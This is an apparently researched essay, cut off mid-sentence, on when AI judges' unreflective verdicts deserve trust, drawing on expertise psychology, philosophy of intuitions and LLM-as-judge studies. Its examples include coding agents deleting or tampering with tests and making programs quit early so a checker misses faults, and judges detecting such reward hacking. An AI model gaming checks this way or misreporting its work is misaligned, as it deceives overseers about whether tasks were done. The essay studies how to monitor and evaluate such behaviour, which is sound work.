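# How Far to Trust an AI System's Unreflective Judgments on Novel or Contested Cases

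## What is an AI system's unreflective judgment, and what makes a case novel or contested?

People ask AI systems to judge many things, such as whether an answer is good enough, whether a software agent broke a rule, or who is to blame in a quarrel. Often they want the verdict at once, as a word or a number. An unreflective verdict is one the system gives before, or without, writing out any reasoning about the case. A reasoned verdict is one it gives after writing out such reasoning. Most of these verdicts come from large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to continue a text. An AI judge is a language model used to score, compare or classify the outputs or actions of people or other AI systems. Developers use AI judges in place of human evaluators. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) notes that developers also use them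 to supply rewards while another model is in training and to pick the best of several responses.

In an invented example, a company gives a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) a program that fails one of its tests, and tells the agent to make the test suite pass. The agent deletes the failing test and reports that the test was wrong. An AI judge then receives the record of the work and the question "Did the agent cheat? Answer yes or no." The judge answers "Yes". Nobody had told the agent whether it could remove tests, and the record does not show whether this one was wrong.

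Real agents do similar things. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could also edit the tests. In six cases Google's Gemini deleted the testing script, each time with a correct solution in place. An automatic detector flagged any such deletion as reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. But the researchers put these deletions in a milder category, because the likely cause was training to tidy up after a job.

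### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model reads everything in its context, here the record and the question, and computes a raw score for every token on the list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, selects one token. If *z* is the score of a token and *T* a setting called temperature, the probability of token *i* is

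$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the judge's scores are 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No", with everything else too low to matter. The probability of "Yes" is then 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 2, because a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If the decoder samples, meaning that it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, asking the same question twice at temperature 1 gives different verdicts about 39% of the time. With the same scores, a decoder that always picks the most likely token answers "Yes" every time. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer can't tell how close the scores were.

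Setting the temperature to zero does not quite guarantee a repeatable answer either. Hydari and Iqbal explain that commercial services usually process different customers' requests in batches, and that the size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change the verdict.

When the system writes reasoning first, each token it produces joins the context for the next one. The final "Yes" or "No" then depends on the case and on the reasoning that happened to come before it. In symbols, with *r* standing for a possible piece of reasoning,

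$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{case}) = \sum_r P(r\mid\text{case})\,P(\text{yes}\mid\text{case}, r)$$

Reasoning gives the system more computation and a place to put intermediate results, but it is also sampled text, and an early error can carry through to the verdict. Some current systems hide their reasoning from the user. As Hydari and Iqbal note, a hidden trace is still a sequence of tokens, so a bare "Yes" that follows one is a reasoned verdict.

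### Why "intuition" is only an analogy

A model's one-word answer may resemble human intuition. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of human decisions, described intuition as subconscious pattern recognition, and language models are good at patterns. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) compares a language model's workings to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast and associative side of human thought, but warns that the label is a metaphor. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines intuition as an immediate response or a short chain of text, and deliberation as a long chain. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) is more cautious and calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic". On that view, the patterns of inputs and outputs are alike, but we can't infer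 anything from this about the underlying computation.

The caution seems right, because a language model's quick answer need not come from a single associative step. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on the company's own Claude models that found a small set of internal activity patterns, each tied to a word, that carry steps Claude never writes down. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a pattern for "spider" is active before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. When they suppressed such patterns, multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, but Claude still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before.

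A "Yes" about the deleted test could therefore result from several silent steps or from something much closer to a reflex, and the word would look the same either way. The analogy with humans also fails at the level of mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's summary, notes that the human counterpart depends on recurrent loops between brain regions, whereas the model's version operates within a single forward pass. The paper also calls its measuring technique imperfect (it picks up only concepts that fit into one token), so this is early evidence from a developer studying its own product. "Unreflective" is best taken as describing the procedure, meaning that the system wrote out no reasoning before giving its verdict.

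### Ways of asking for a quick verdict

The elicitation protocol is how someone asks for a verdict, including the wording, the answer options, whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation, and where the instructions appear. The simplest protocol is a forced choice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models 2,939 personal quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that there was too little information.

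A score is the other common format. In one prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must rate a response from 0 to 100 as a single integer "with no explanation". The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also requires a score, but has a line for step-by-step analysis above it. Only the score from the first prompt is unreflective, provided the model did no hidden reasoning first.

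An evaluator with access to the probabilities can use them instead of the one-word answer, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does when judges compare two texts. In the deleted-test case, this would give 0.73 instead of "Yes", which is more informative and just as quick.

In many protocols, including the standard condition in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the model gives a verdict and then an explanation. The verdict is not a considered judgment, even though reasons follow it, because it is fixed before the model generates the first word of the explanation. The model then computes the explanation from a context that contains the verdict, so the explanation can fit the verdict well and still have had no part in producing it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat such explanations as possible rationalisations. They also tested the reverse order, and putting the explanation first changed many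 verdicts.

The wording of the instructions can also influence a verdict. In *FrogNano* (2026), the instructions for a judge of coding agents state that a cruder filter has already flagged each case and that most flagged cases are false alarms. A "no" from that judge is weaker evidence of innocence than a "no" from a judge without the warning. Some one-word verdicts also follow an investigation. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let their judge search the task files and run commands before it ruled on whether an agent had cheated. It flagged 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, but that figure is little evidence of how the same model would do if it had to answer immediately.

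### Novel cases and contested cases

A novel case differs from the system's training examples in a way that bears on the right verdict. A contested case is one on which informed people disagree after considering the same facts. The two properties are independent, as these examples show.

| | Uncontested | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An agent copies the expected test answers straight into its program. | A bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and not five. |
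| **Novel** | An agent makes a program quit just before the step that would crash, so that the checker misses the fault. | An agent deletes a test that contradicts the written requirements, and openly reports having done so. |

In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, the judge flagged three attempts of the kind in the lower left cell. The lower right cell is the deleted-test example with one more fact filled in.

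Deciding which row a case belongs in is mostly guesswork, because novelty is relative to training data, which developers seldom let outsiders see. The data surely includes agents deleting tests, probably more often to cheat than for honest reasons, but only someone who could search it would know how often the test was wrong. Researchers usually rely on recent dates instead. van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the overlap with known training sets. This makes it less likely that a model has seen the same post, but it doesn't make the dispute novel, since a 2025 argument over a wedding invitation may differ from a thousand earlier ones only in its names and dates. An old case can also be novel to a system if nothing like it was in the training data.

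Whether a case is contested is easier to observe, though people often confuse disagreement with missing information. If reading the requirements would settle the argument over the deleted test, the case is unresolved rather than contested. It is contested if everyone accepts that the test was wrong and that the agent said so, but some still think removing it without permission was cheating.

The *EvilGenie* study has something close to this in nine problems with faulty tests. The tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem's own specification, and in some cases an agent could hardly pass without tampering. The researchers compared AI judges with human review on 308 submissions from two agents. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, made four errors on the 18 submissions for faulty problems and none on the rest. Gabor and colleagues add that on many of the faulty problems it was unclear what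 should count as reward hacking, and that nearly all the verdicts they marked wrong for another judge, GPT-5, could be reasonably defended. An "error" here therefore means a disagreement with the reviewers. The sample is also small, with only 12 instances of reward hacking, and the researchers did not check every submission that the judges had passed.

Disagreement among people doesn't prove that a case is contested. Feng and colleagues cite two widely used collections of human ratings in which agreement was only 66% and 63%. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of taste, but raters also overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. The definition of a contested case requires disagreement among informed people, and a hurried rater may not be informed.

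### What a verdict is for, and how to measure it

Someone who asks whether the agent cheated may want the correct answer. They may instead want a prediction of what people would say. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes approximating human preferences as a key objective of AI judges. Or they may be studying the judge and want evidence of how it tends to treat agents that delete tests.

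A single "Yes" can be useful for one of these purposes and not for another. Suppose the test did contradict the requirements, and a company rule that the judge never saw allows agents to remove such tests. The verdict is then incorrect. But if eight in ten engineers shown the same record would have called it cheating, the verdict is still a good prediction of what engineers would say. A single "Yes" is weak evidence about the judge whether or not the agent cheated, because a sampling decoder might have produced "No" on the next run and another protocol might have shifted the probabilities. Asking repeatedly with varied wording would tell a researcher much more about the judge, but would not settle whether the agent cheated.

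The measures of quality differ in a similar way. Consistency is agreement among a system's own verdicts, and it can be measured without knowing the right answer. The simplest check is to repeat exactly the same question. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this, their models' verdicts changed in 4–13% of cases. This share is the noise floor, and any claim that a change to the case altered the verdicts must show that more of them changed than this. Feng and colleagues asked judges to compare two answers in both orders and counted how often the preference (first or second) failed to reverse when the order did. Across thirteen models, this measure closely tracked performance on two benchmarks with known answers (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89).

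Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answer, so it is defined only where a right answer exists. The correlation between consistency and accuracy suggests that consistent judges tend to be accurate in those cases. It cannot show the same for contested cases, because correctness there is undefined, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva say of moral judgment. Human judgment is not a reliable standard here, since Feng and colleagues found that human raters were often inconsistent too.

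A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 73% of the verdicts it gives with 73% confidence are correct. The token formula doesn't ensure this. The 73% is the chance that the model outputs "Yes", and we need to check known cases to see whether it is also the chance that the agent cheated. One method tested in *Who can we trust?* fits a separate temperature for each judge so that its probabilities better match human judgments. This calibrates the judge for the second job above, predicting people's judgments, but not for the first.

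A judge can score well on all three measures and still be useless. With 12 cheats among 308 submissions, a program that always answers "No" with 96% confidence would be perfectly consistent, about 96% accurate and well calibrated, but it would never catch a cheat.

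## When does a quick judgment deserve trust?

We can evaluate a judge by its test scores and also by how it acquired its skill, which psychologists have studied in people for decades. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses, whose snap judgments are often excellent, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors people make when they trust a first impression. They expected to disagree when they began a joint paper, but they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that skilled intuition depends on an environment with regular cues and on enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

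### Regular cues and practice with feedback

An environment has regular cues if observable features have a stable relation to later events or to how well an action turns out. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, but a share probably gives none that it will rise, because traders would already have acted on any public sign and moved the price. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker counts as regular because skill reliably improves the odds, although good players lose many hands.

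Practice improves intuitive judgment when feedback is quick and unambiguous. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Interviewers went through specific incidents with them and identified the cues they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So an inability to explain a judgment isn't in itself a reason to dismiss it.

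Practice does harm in environments where the feedback is misleading, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

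People with no skill at a task still get intuitive answers, which feel much like skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a final-year student who read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They answer the easier question of how impressive her reading was. An AI judge could make a similar substitution if it answered "Did the agent cheat?" by checking only whether a test had disappeared. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy here, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

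Skill is also uneven, and Kahneman and Klein think this is typical of professionals. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Observers, and often the professionals themselves, have trouble seeing where the expertise stops.

### What a language model practises on

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a dispute between those who credit these systems with human-like capacities and those who see only shallow pattern matching. This dispute matters less for quick judgments than it might seem. Kahneman and Klein share Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and on that view a skilled nurse also matches patterns. Whether a quick judgment deserves trust depends on how good the patterns are, which in turn depends on the training.

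Most of a model's practice comes from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across a huge collection of text and the training procedure corrects it. Feedback could hardly be quicker or clearer, but it concerns what somebody wrote and not whether they were right. Suppose the text contains many records like that of the deleted test, and a share *q* of the writers call the deletion cheating. If the model gives "cheated" a probability of *p*, the average penalty under the standard training rule is

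$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero when *p* = *q*. If 70% of writers call such deletions cheating, the model minimises its penalty by giving "cheated" a probability of 70%, even if those writers are wrong. Pretraining is therefore good practice for predicting what people would say, which helps the model be right only on subjects where the people who write about them are usually right.

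Developers often train the model further on human preference ratings. People compare two responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This feedback measures approval, which overlaps with correctness but isn't the same. The weaknesses that Feng and colleagues describe in raters make this a partly wicked environment. Training rewards a model for giving raters the verdict they already believed, and more of this training strengthens the habit.

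Automatically checked tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with test suites, come closest to the fire commander's situation because each attempt gets a clear pass or fail. But the checker can be wrong. Some of the tests in Gabor and colleagues' study rejected valid answers, and an agent trained on them would lose reward for being right and could gain it by tampering. The auditor's problem also applies, since a model with a lot of checked practice at writing programs may have had none at deciding whether another agent behaved honestly.

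The same model may therefore have excellent practice behind one quick verdict and almost none behind the next. Both arrive as a single word.

### Why novel and contested cases cause different trouble

In a novel case, good cues may exist that the system never had the chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire crew in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has suffered unexpected damage. A cue that the system did learn may even mislead it. Some of the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses used were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who had practised only on adults could have been confidently wrong about a newborn. Deleting a test may mislead in the same way, because it is usually a bad sign but may be a conscientious repair in the rare case where the test contradicts the requirements.

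Klein regards noticing that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians sense that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. An AI judge that must answer "Yes" or "No" cannot report that a case seems abnormal. An option like "too little information", which van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models, partly solves this, but a case can be strange even when no information is missing.

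More practice doesn't fix quick judgments on contested cases, because the environment provides no outcome for cues to predict. Share prices are hard to predict, but tomorrow's price will show who was right. If informed people agree on every fact about the deleted test and still disagree about whether the agent cheated, no later event will settle the matter. The only available feedback is somebody's opinion, and a system that trains on it gets better at matching the people who supplied it.

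There is good evidence that simple statistical formulas do well where human intuition does badly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with human judgment, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since a formula always gives the same output for the same input.

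Language models have only part of this advantage. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same input, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models sometimes did not. Kahneman and Klein also list what a successful formula requires, including conditions that are unlikely to change, a reliable criterion of success (which contested cases lack), and a body of similar cases (which novel cases lack).

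### Cummins's telescope

If a judge's history doesn't settle how far to trust it, we could check its verdicts. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998) that checking philosophical intuitions is either impossible or pointless. Philosophers often use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they test a principle against their judgments about particular cases, then adjust the principle, the judgments or both until they fit. Cummins compares this to science, where researchers adjust theories to fit observations and dismiss some observations as noise. He thinks the method gets its authority from this resemblance, in which case intuitions have to play the role that observations play in science.

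Scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper answer, Cummins says, was to point it at things of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. (Philosophers call this calibration, but it is a different thing from the match between a judge's stated confidence and its accuracy.)

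To check an intuition in this way, we would need a set of cases with known answers. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out Cummins's conditions for those answers. They can't come from intuition, or from any other source that itself needs checking, such as the intuitions of experts. Cases on which everyone already agrees would make the test pointless. The only remaining source is a well-developed theory of the subject, supported by virtues such as simplicity and fertility. But anyone who had such a theory could get the answer directly from it, so we could check intuitions only where we didn't need them.

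Cummins adds that philosophical intuitions most plausibly come from tacit theories, which are very likely to be inaccurate. Suppose a philosopher's half-conscious theory of knowledge makes her feel that a character in a story lacks knowledge. If she then cites that feeling in support of the theory, she is using the theory as evidence for itself. The same problem would arise if an AI judge had learned a rule that deleting tests is cheating, and someone used its verdicts to test that rule.

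For an AI judge, the weaker half of the dilemma is the claim that we don't need a quick verdict if we can check it. Checking every verdict can cost too much. An engineer might settle the deleted-test case by reading the requirements for an hour. A company with 100,000 such records can't pay for an hour on each, but it can pay to check 300 chosen at random. A judge with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding no errors is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The other 99,700 quick verdicts are then useful, even though an engineer could have checked any of them.

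The other half concerns cases where nobody can find the answer independently. Cummins's own example, Galileo's telescope, supports his critics here. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's point that people checked the telescope on earthly objects such as towers, not on lunar mountains. Martin Horky, one of Galileo's opponents, exploited the lack of tests on the moon. Trusting the telescope meant extending its track record from things people could inspect to things they couldn't, so a ban on doing that would rule out the telescope too.

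Irikefe also argues that Cummins's standard would rule out trusting eyesight. A specialist who tests a patient's vision relies on their own, and even if someone has tested the specialist's vision, the chain still ends with someone whose vision is untested. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has pointed out that we can check sight against touch, whereas intuitions don't divide into kinds that could check one another. Irikefe replies that touch is just as uncertified as sight. That is true, but I don't think it removes the difference, because two sources that err independently will seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence even if nobody has certified either. AI judges can't easily support each other in this way, because they learn from much the same text and may share their errors.

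In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Jonathan Weinberg and four co-authors held that Cummins had overlooked the idea of carrying a track record over. They thought that checking philosophical intuitions this way might one day succeed, but that no good option was yet available. Irikefe argues that philosophers can already do it.

A judge's record on checkable cases isn't enough to establish its accuracy on uncheckable ones. Suppose 80% of a judge's cases are checkable and it gets 95% of those right. Its accuracy over all cases could be anywhere from 76%, if it gets every uncheckable case wrong, to 96%, if it gets every one right. To narrow that range, we need a reason to think that the same process produces both sets of verdicts and that the uncheckable cases don't differ in a way that disrupts it. We had such a reason for the telescope, because lenses bend light from a tower and light from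 the moon in the same way. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model reaches a verdict on cheating.

In the study by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-4.1's record on sound problems did not carry over to problems with faulty tests, where the usual cues stopped being reliable. It made no errors on the sound problems but disagreed with the human reviewers several times on those with faulty tests. An overseer who had checked only the sound problems would have expected almost no errors elsewhere.

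A practical way to decide whether to trust an AI system on novel cases is to test it on cases less and less like its likely training examples. If its accuracy holds up, trusting it on cases slightly less familiar than those tested is reasonable, but not if its accuracy falls. This test doesn't work for contested cases, because they have no agreed answers to measure accuracy against.

### The dispute over human judgments about strange cases

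Philosophers have debated a similar question about human judgments. Much of ethics and the theory of knowledge relies on verdicts about invented situations, such as whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* reviews experiments in which these verdicts shifted with the order of the cases, the wording, the respondent's mood, and racially charged names for the characters. Machery concluded in a 2017 book that philosophers should suspend judgment about such cases, partly because the cases are unusual and they separate features that normally go together. In everyday life, for example, killing someone rarely saves five others, so people get little practice at weighing the two.

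There are reasons to doubt the common reply that trained philosophers would do better than the respondents, who were mostly ordinary people. *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues, 2010) compares this claim with research on expertise. It raises the objection that Kahneman and Klein's conditions would suggest, which is that a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary case gets nothing like the feedback a chess player gets soon after a blunder. Experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman support this objection, since the order of trolley-type cases influenced philosophers at least as much as it influenced other people.

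People who choose philosophy may be different from the start, so comparing philosophers with everyone else can't show what the training did. Researchers therefore followed 226 students of philosophy and cognitive science at the University of Warsaw, using the cognitive science students as a control group. Over three and a half years, the students answered the same questions about ten well-known cases up to seven times. The researchers combined each answer with the student's confidence to get a score from −5 to +5.

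The largest changes came in the first semester, after the philosophy students had discussed two of the cases in their course on knowledge. One was a Gettier case, in which someone has a well-supported belief that is true only by luck. Compared with the control group, the philosophy students' willingness to call this knowledge fell by about 2.3 points. In the other, a driver sees a real barn in a region full of fake ones, and here too the students moved towards the textbook answer. A third case about knowledge, which the course didn't cover, involves a man whose implanted device gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Their verdicts on this case changed far less.

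If the course had taught a general skill at judging knowledge, its effects should have spread to the third case. The researchers thought it more likely that students had simply adopted the accepted verdicts on the cases they had studied. The study is limited because the control group also took some philosophy, and three and a half years may be too short for expertise to develop. Still, the result looks much like the contamination Cummins described. The textbook verdicts may well be correct, but a student who has absorbed one no longer provides independent evidence for it. Similarly, an AI judge's correct answers on famous cases are weak evidence that it will judge well on cases its training didn't cover, even within the same subject.

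In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) says he had expected intuitions to differ greatly between cultures and situations, but newer evidence mostly fails to show such differences. He says he has no idea why. His earlier work cited 30 studies, with a total of 12,696 participants, in which intuitions held steady. Stich and Machery disagree, citing 100 studies that report differences between populations. The dispute is still open, and is partly about how large a difference has to be before it matters.

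Even if Knobe is right, stable intuitions can be wrong. He reanalysed data from a large cross-cultural study that asked whether a person could have free will in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix everything that happens later. About 47% of participants said yes and 53% said no. Whichever answer is correct, roughly half of the participants were wrong, and they would still be wrong if every country split in a similar way. Likewise, an AI judge must give the same verdict under every wording to deserve trust, but this consistency is not enough to show that the verdict is correct.

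Kauppinen accepts that the experiments give some cause for worry, but he defends the use of strange cases because, he says, philosophers don't in practice rely on isolated first reactions. They compare a case with similar ones, ask what theoretical question it is meant to settle, and revise their verdicts under criticism. He also follows the philosopher Robert Audi in denying that an intuition has to be a gut reaction. A critic may study a painting for a long time and then simply see what is distinctive about it, without inferring this from a premise. Kauppinen is defending judgments that take longer than a one-word answer, so his argument gives little support to an AI judge that has written nothing before its verdict.

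In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls, who made reflective equilibrium famous, counted only "considered judgments", which people make when the common excuses for error don't apply. He set aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

An evaluator can easily imitate part of this filter with a language model by discarding verdicts where "Yes" and "No" were almost equally likely. But that removes only errors made with hesitation, and Kahneman and Klein's work on confidence suggests that many errors are made without it. The rest of the filter has no exact counterpart. The closest thing to a judge with a stake in the answer may be a model whose instructions favour a particular verdict, and whoever writes the instructions can at least avoid that.

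### Could machines have better intuitions than people?

Some researchers want to use language models in place of human respondents. One group generated machine counterparts of more than 500 people, including physicists and philosophers of science, and found that the two populations had similar philosophical views on average. The machines were less inclined to scientific realism (roughly, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is), and their views were more coherent. In work like this, a machine's answer is good if it matches the human one.

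The preprint *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* defends a more ambitious proposal, which it calls non-predictive research. Researchers would not expect a model's verdicts to match people's, and would in effect treat the model's as superior. It argues that human respondents are a doubtful standard because they misunderstand the concepts in thought experiments and react to irrelevant details, and that models may soon be able to avoid both faults. If they did, a model's disagreement with human respondents would no longer automatically count against it.

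The preprint tests the idea on free will and determinism, where misunderstanding is a problem. Knobe describes a debate in which some researchers attribute the "yes" answers to confusion and others attribute the "no" answers to confusion. The models showed better comprehension than human participants, especially of what a deterministic scenario involves, but they remained highly sensitive to framing and question order. The preprint concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions and would need substantial technical improvement to become one.

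The models' better comprehension counts in their favour, since a verdict based on a misreading is worth very little. It also shows that a judge can understand a case and still be swayed by its wording, so an evaluator has to check for both. Newer models may be less affected by framing and order. But even a model that was unaffected by them would have learned about free will largely from what people have written, including the philosophers whose theories its verdicts were supposed to test, and no one could have told it during training which of them was right.

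## How can one test whether a verdict rests on the right features?

A judge can give the correct verdict for a bad reason. One that says "Yes" whenever a test file has disappeared will catch most of the agents that cheated by deleting tests, but it will also condemn every agent that had permission to delete them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at one co-author's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. The distinction also applies to a judge of cheating, and it matters most for novel cases, where a familiar cue can mislead.

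The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing for competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines one of them, the "facsimile problem", as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. The roadmap proposes using questions the model can't have seen, such as an odd case about artificial insemination. Another obstacle is that many considerations interact, while some details of a case are irrelevant. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The last obstacle is pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so it is hard to say what verdict to expect.

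### Why agreement with people is not enough

Most evaluations compare a model's verdicts with human ones, a practice that *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises. Suppose human reviewers look at 100 records in which an agent deleted tests. They call 90 of them cheating, but not the other ten, because in those the user had allowed the agent to edit tests. A judge that checks only whether a file is missing labels all 100 as cheating and so agrees with the reviewers on 90% of the records. That figure does not show that the judge is wrong about all ten records where permission made the difference.

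Real sets of labels have similar shortcuts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simple predictor that used only surface properties of a text. It reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets, where guessing between two responses would get about 50%. In one of these sets, RewardBench, the developers tried to remove the influence of length by making sure the preferred responses were no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, always picking the shorter response matches the label on 59.7% of the pairs.

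Agreement also depends on which cases the evaluator chose. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match human judgments well where people largely agree but have trouble matching them where people disagree. The average score on a benchmark of mostly easy cases will therefore overstate how well a model does on contested ones. Giving a contested case a single "correct" label also hides the disagreement among people.

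### Changing one thing at a time

We can learn more by changing a case slightly and asking the system again. *Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, shows two well-known kinds of small change. The first is a slight alteration to a photograph of a panda that makes an image classifier label it a gibbon, though a good judge of images should ignore it. The second is the move of a single pawn, which a good judge of chess should notice because it reverses the tactical meaning of the position.

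One can test whether a verdict rests on the right features by starting with 100 records in which an agent deleted a test without permission. Each record is copied twice. One copy changes the test file's name, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and the other adds a statement from the user that the agent could edit tests, which should. The AI system then judges all three versions. It shows invariance if its verdict stays the same when the name changes, and responsiveness if its verdict changes when the permission is added. A simple score is the number of verdicts that flip when the permission is added minus the number that flip when the name changes.

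| Judge | Flips when the file name changes | Flips when permission is added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge under test | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| Always answers "cheated" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | about 50 | about 50 | about 0 |
| Flips after any edit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Flips after most edits | 70 | 92 | 22 |

The judge that always answers "cheated" shows why testing invariance isn't enough. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, and they say that earlier work on AI judges measured invariance almost exclusively. Their further claim that no single number can tell a valid judge from a broken one seems too strong, because the difference score is 100 for a perfect judge and 0 for both a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does. But the first and last judges in the table have the same score, even though the last one changes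 its verdict on 70 records because of a file name, so it is better to report both flip rates, as Chen and colleagues do.

A score from only 100 pairs of each kind is also imprecise. A coin-tosser could easily score 10 by luck. For the judge's score of 22, the standard error is about 5 points if the flips are independent, so its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere between 12 and 32.

Counting flips can also miss changes in the judge's view. If permission lowers the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 60%, the most likely answer is still "Yes". Chen and colleagues ask judges for a graded score and choose the cutoff themselves. The cutoff affects both flip rates, so they compare judges at the same level of invariance. Otherwise a judge could seem more responsive just because its scores tend to be close to the cutoff.

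An edit can also change more than the feature being tested. Adding a permission makes a record longer and introduces the word "allowed", while renaming a file does neither. If the judge changes its verdict only when the permission is added, it may have reacted to the word. A better control would add a sentence saying that the user allowed the agent to edit the *documentation*, which has almost the same wording but no bearing on the tests. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, matched their comparison phrases this way, using edits of the same size in the same position.

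Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, point out that stability under added noise is weak evidence unless the noise could plausibly have distracted the model. They therefore used distractions from earlier studies, including short emotional stories placed before the case. A model that ignores a new file name gives only weak evidence, since the name was unlikely to distract it.

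Evaluators can change the rule as well as the record. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one experiment that altered only the response and another that altered only the marking criterion. In the deleted-test case, an evaluator could show the judge the same record twice, once with a company policy that permits removing faulty tests and once with a policy that forbids it. A judge that gives the same verdict under both policies is probably applying its own rule.

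### Separating flips from noise

Some flips would have happened without any edit. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords instructions to judges, notes that raw disagreement between two wordings reflects both sensitivity to the wording and the judge's own noise. To separate them, an evaluator needs to know how often the judge changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, and this rate differs a lot between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two Claude models changed 2.5% and 1.2% of their answers when the researchers repeated identical prompts weeks later, while a third model, Luna, changed 14.4%.

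If the judge in the table has a noise floor of 8%, its eight flips are no evidence that file names influence it. Even a judge that answers "cheated" with 96% probability on every record has a floor roughly that high, because it will disagree with itself on 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 8%, of repeated questions.

Noise also makes a judge seem less responsive than it is. Let *n* be the noise floor and *r* the share of relevant changes to which the judge would respond if it had no noise. On relevant pairs, it flips either because it responded and noise didn't interfere, or because it failed to respond and noise produced a flip anyway. If irrelevant changes produce only noise, the difference between the two flip rates is

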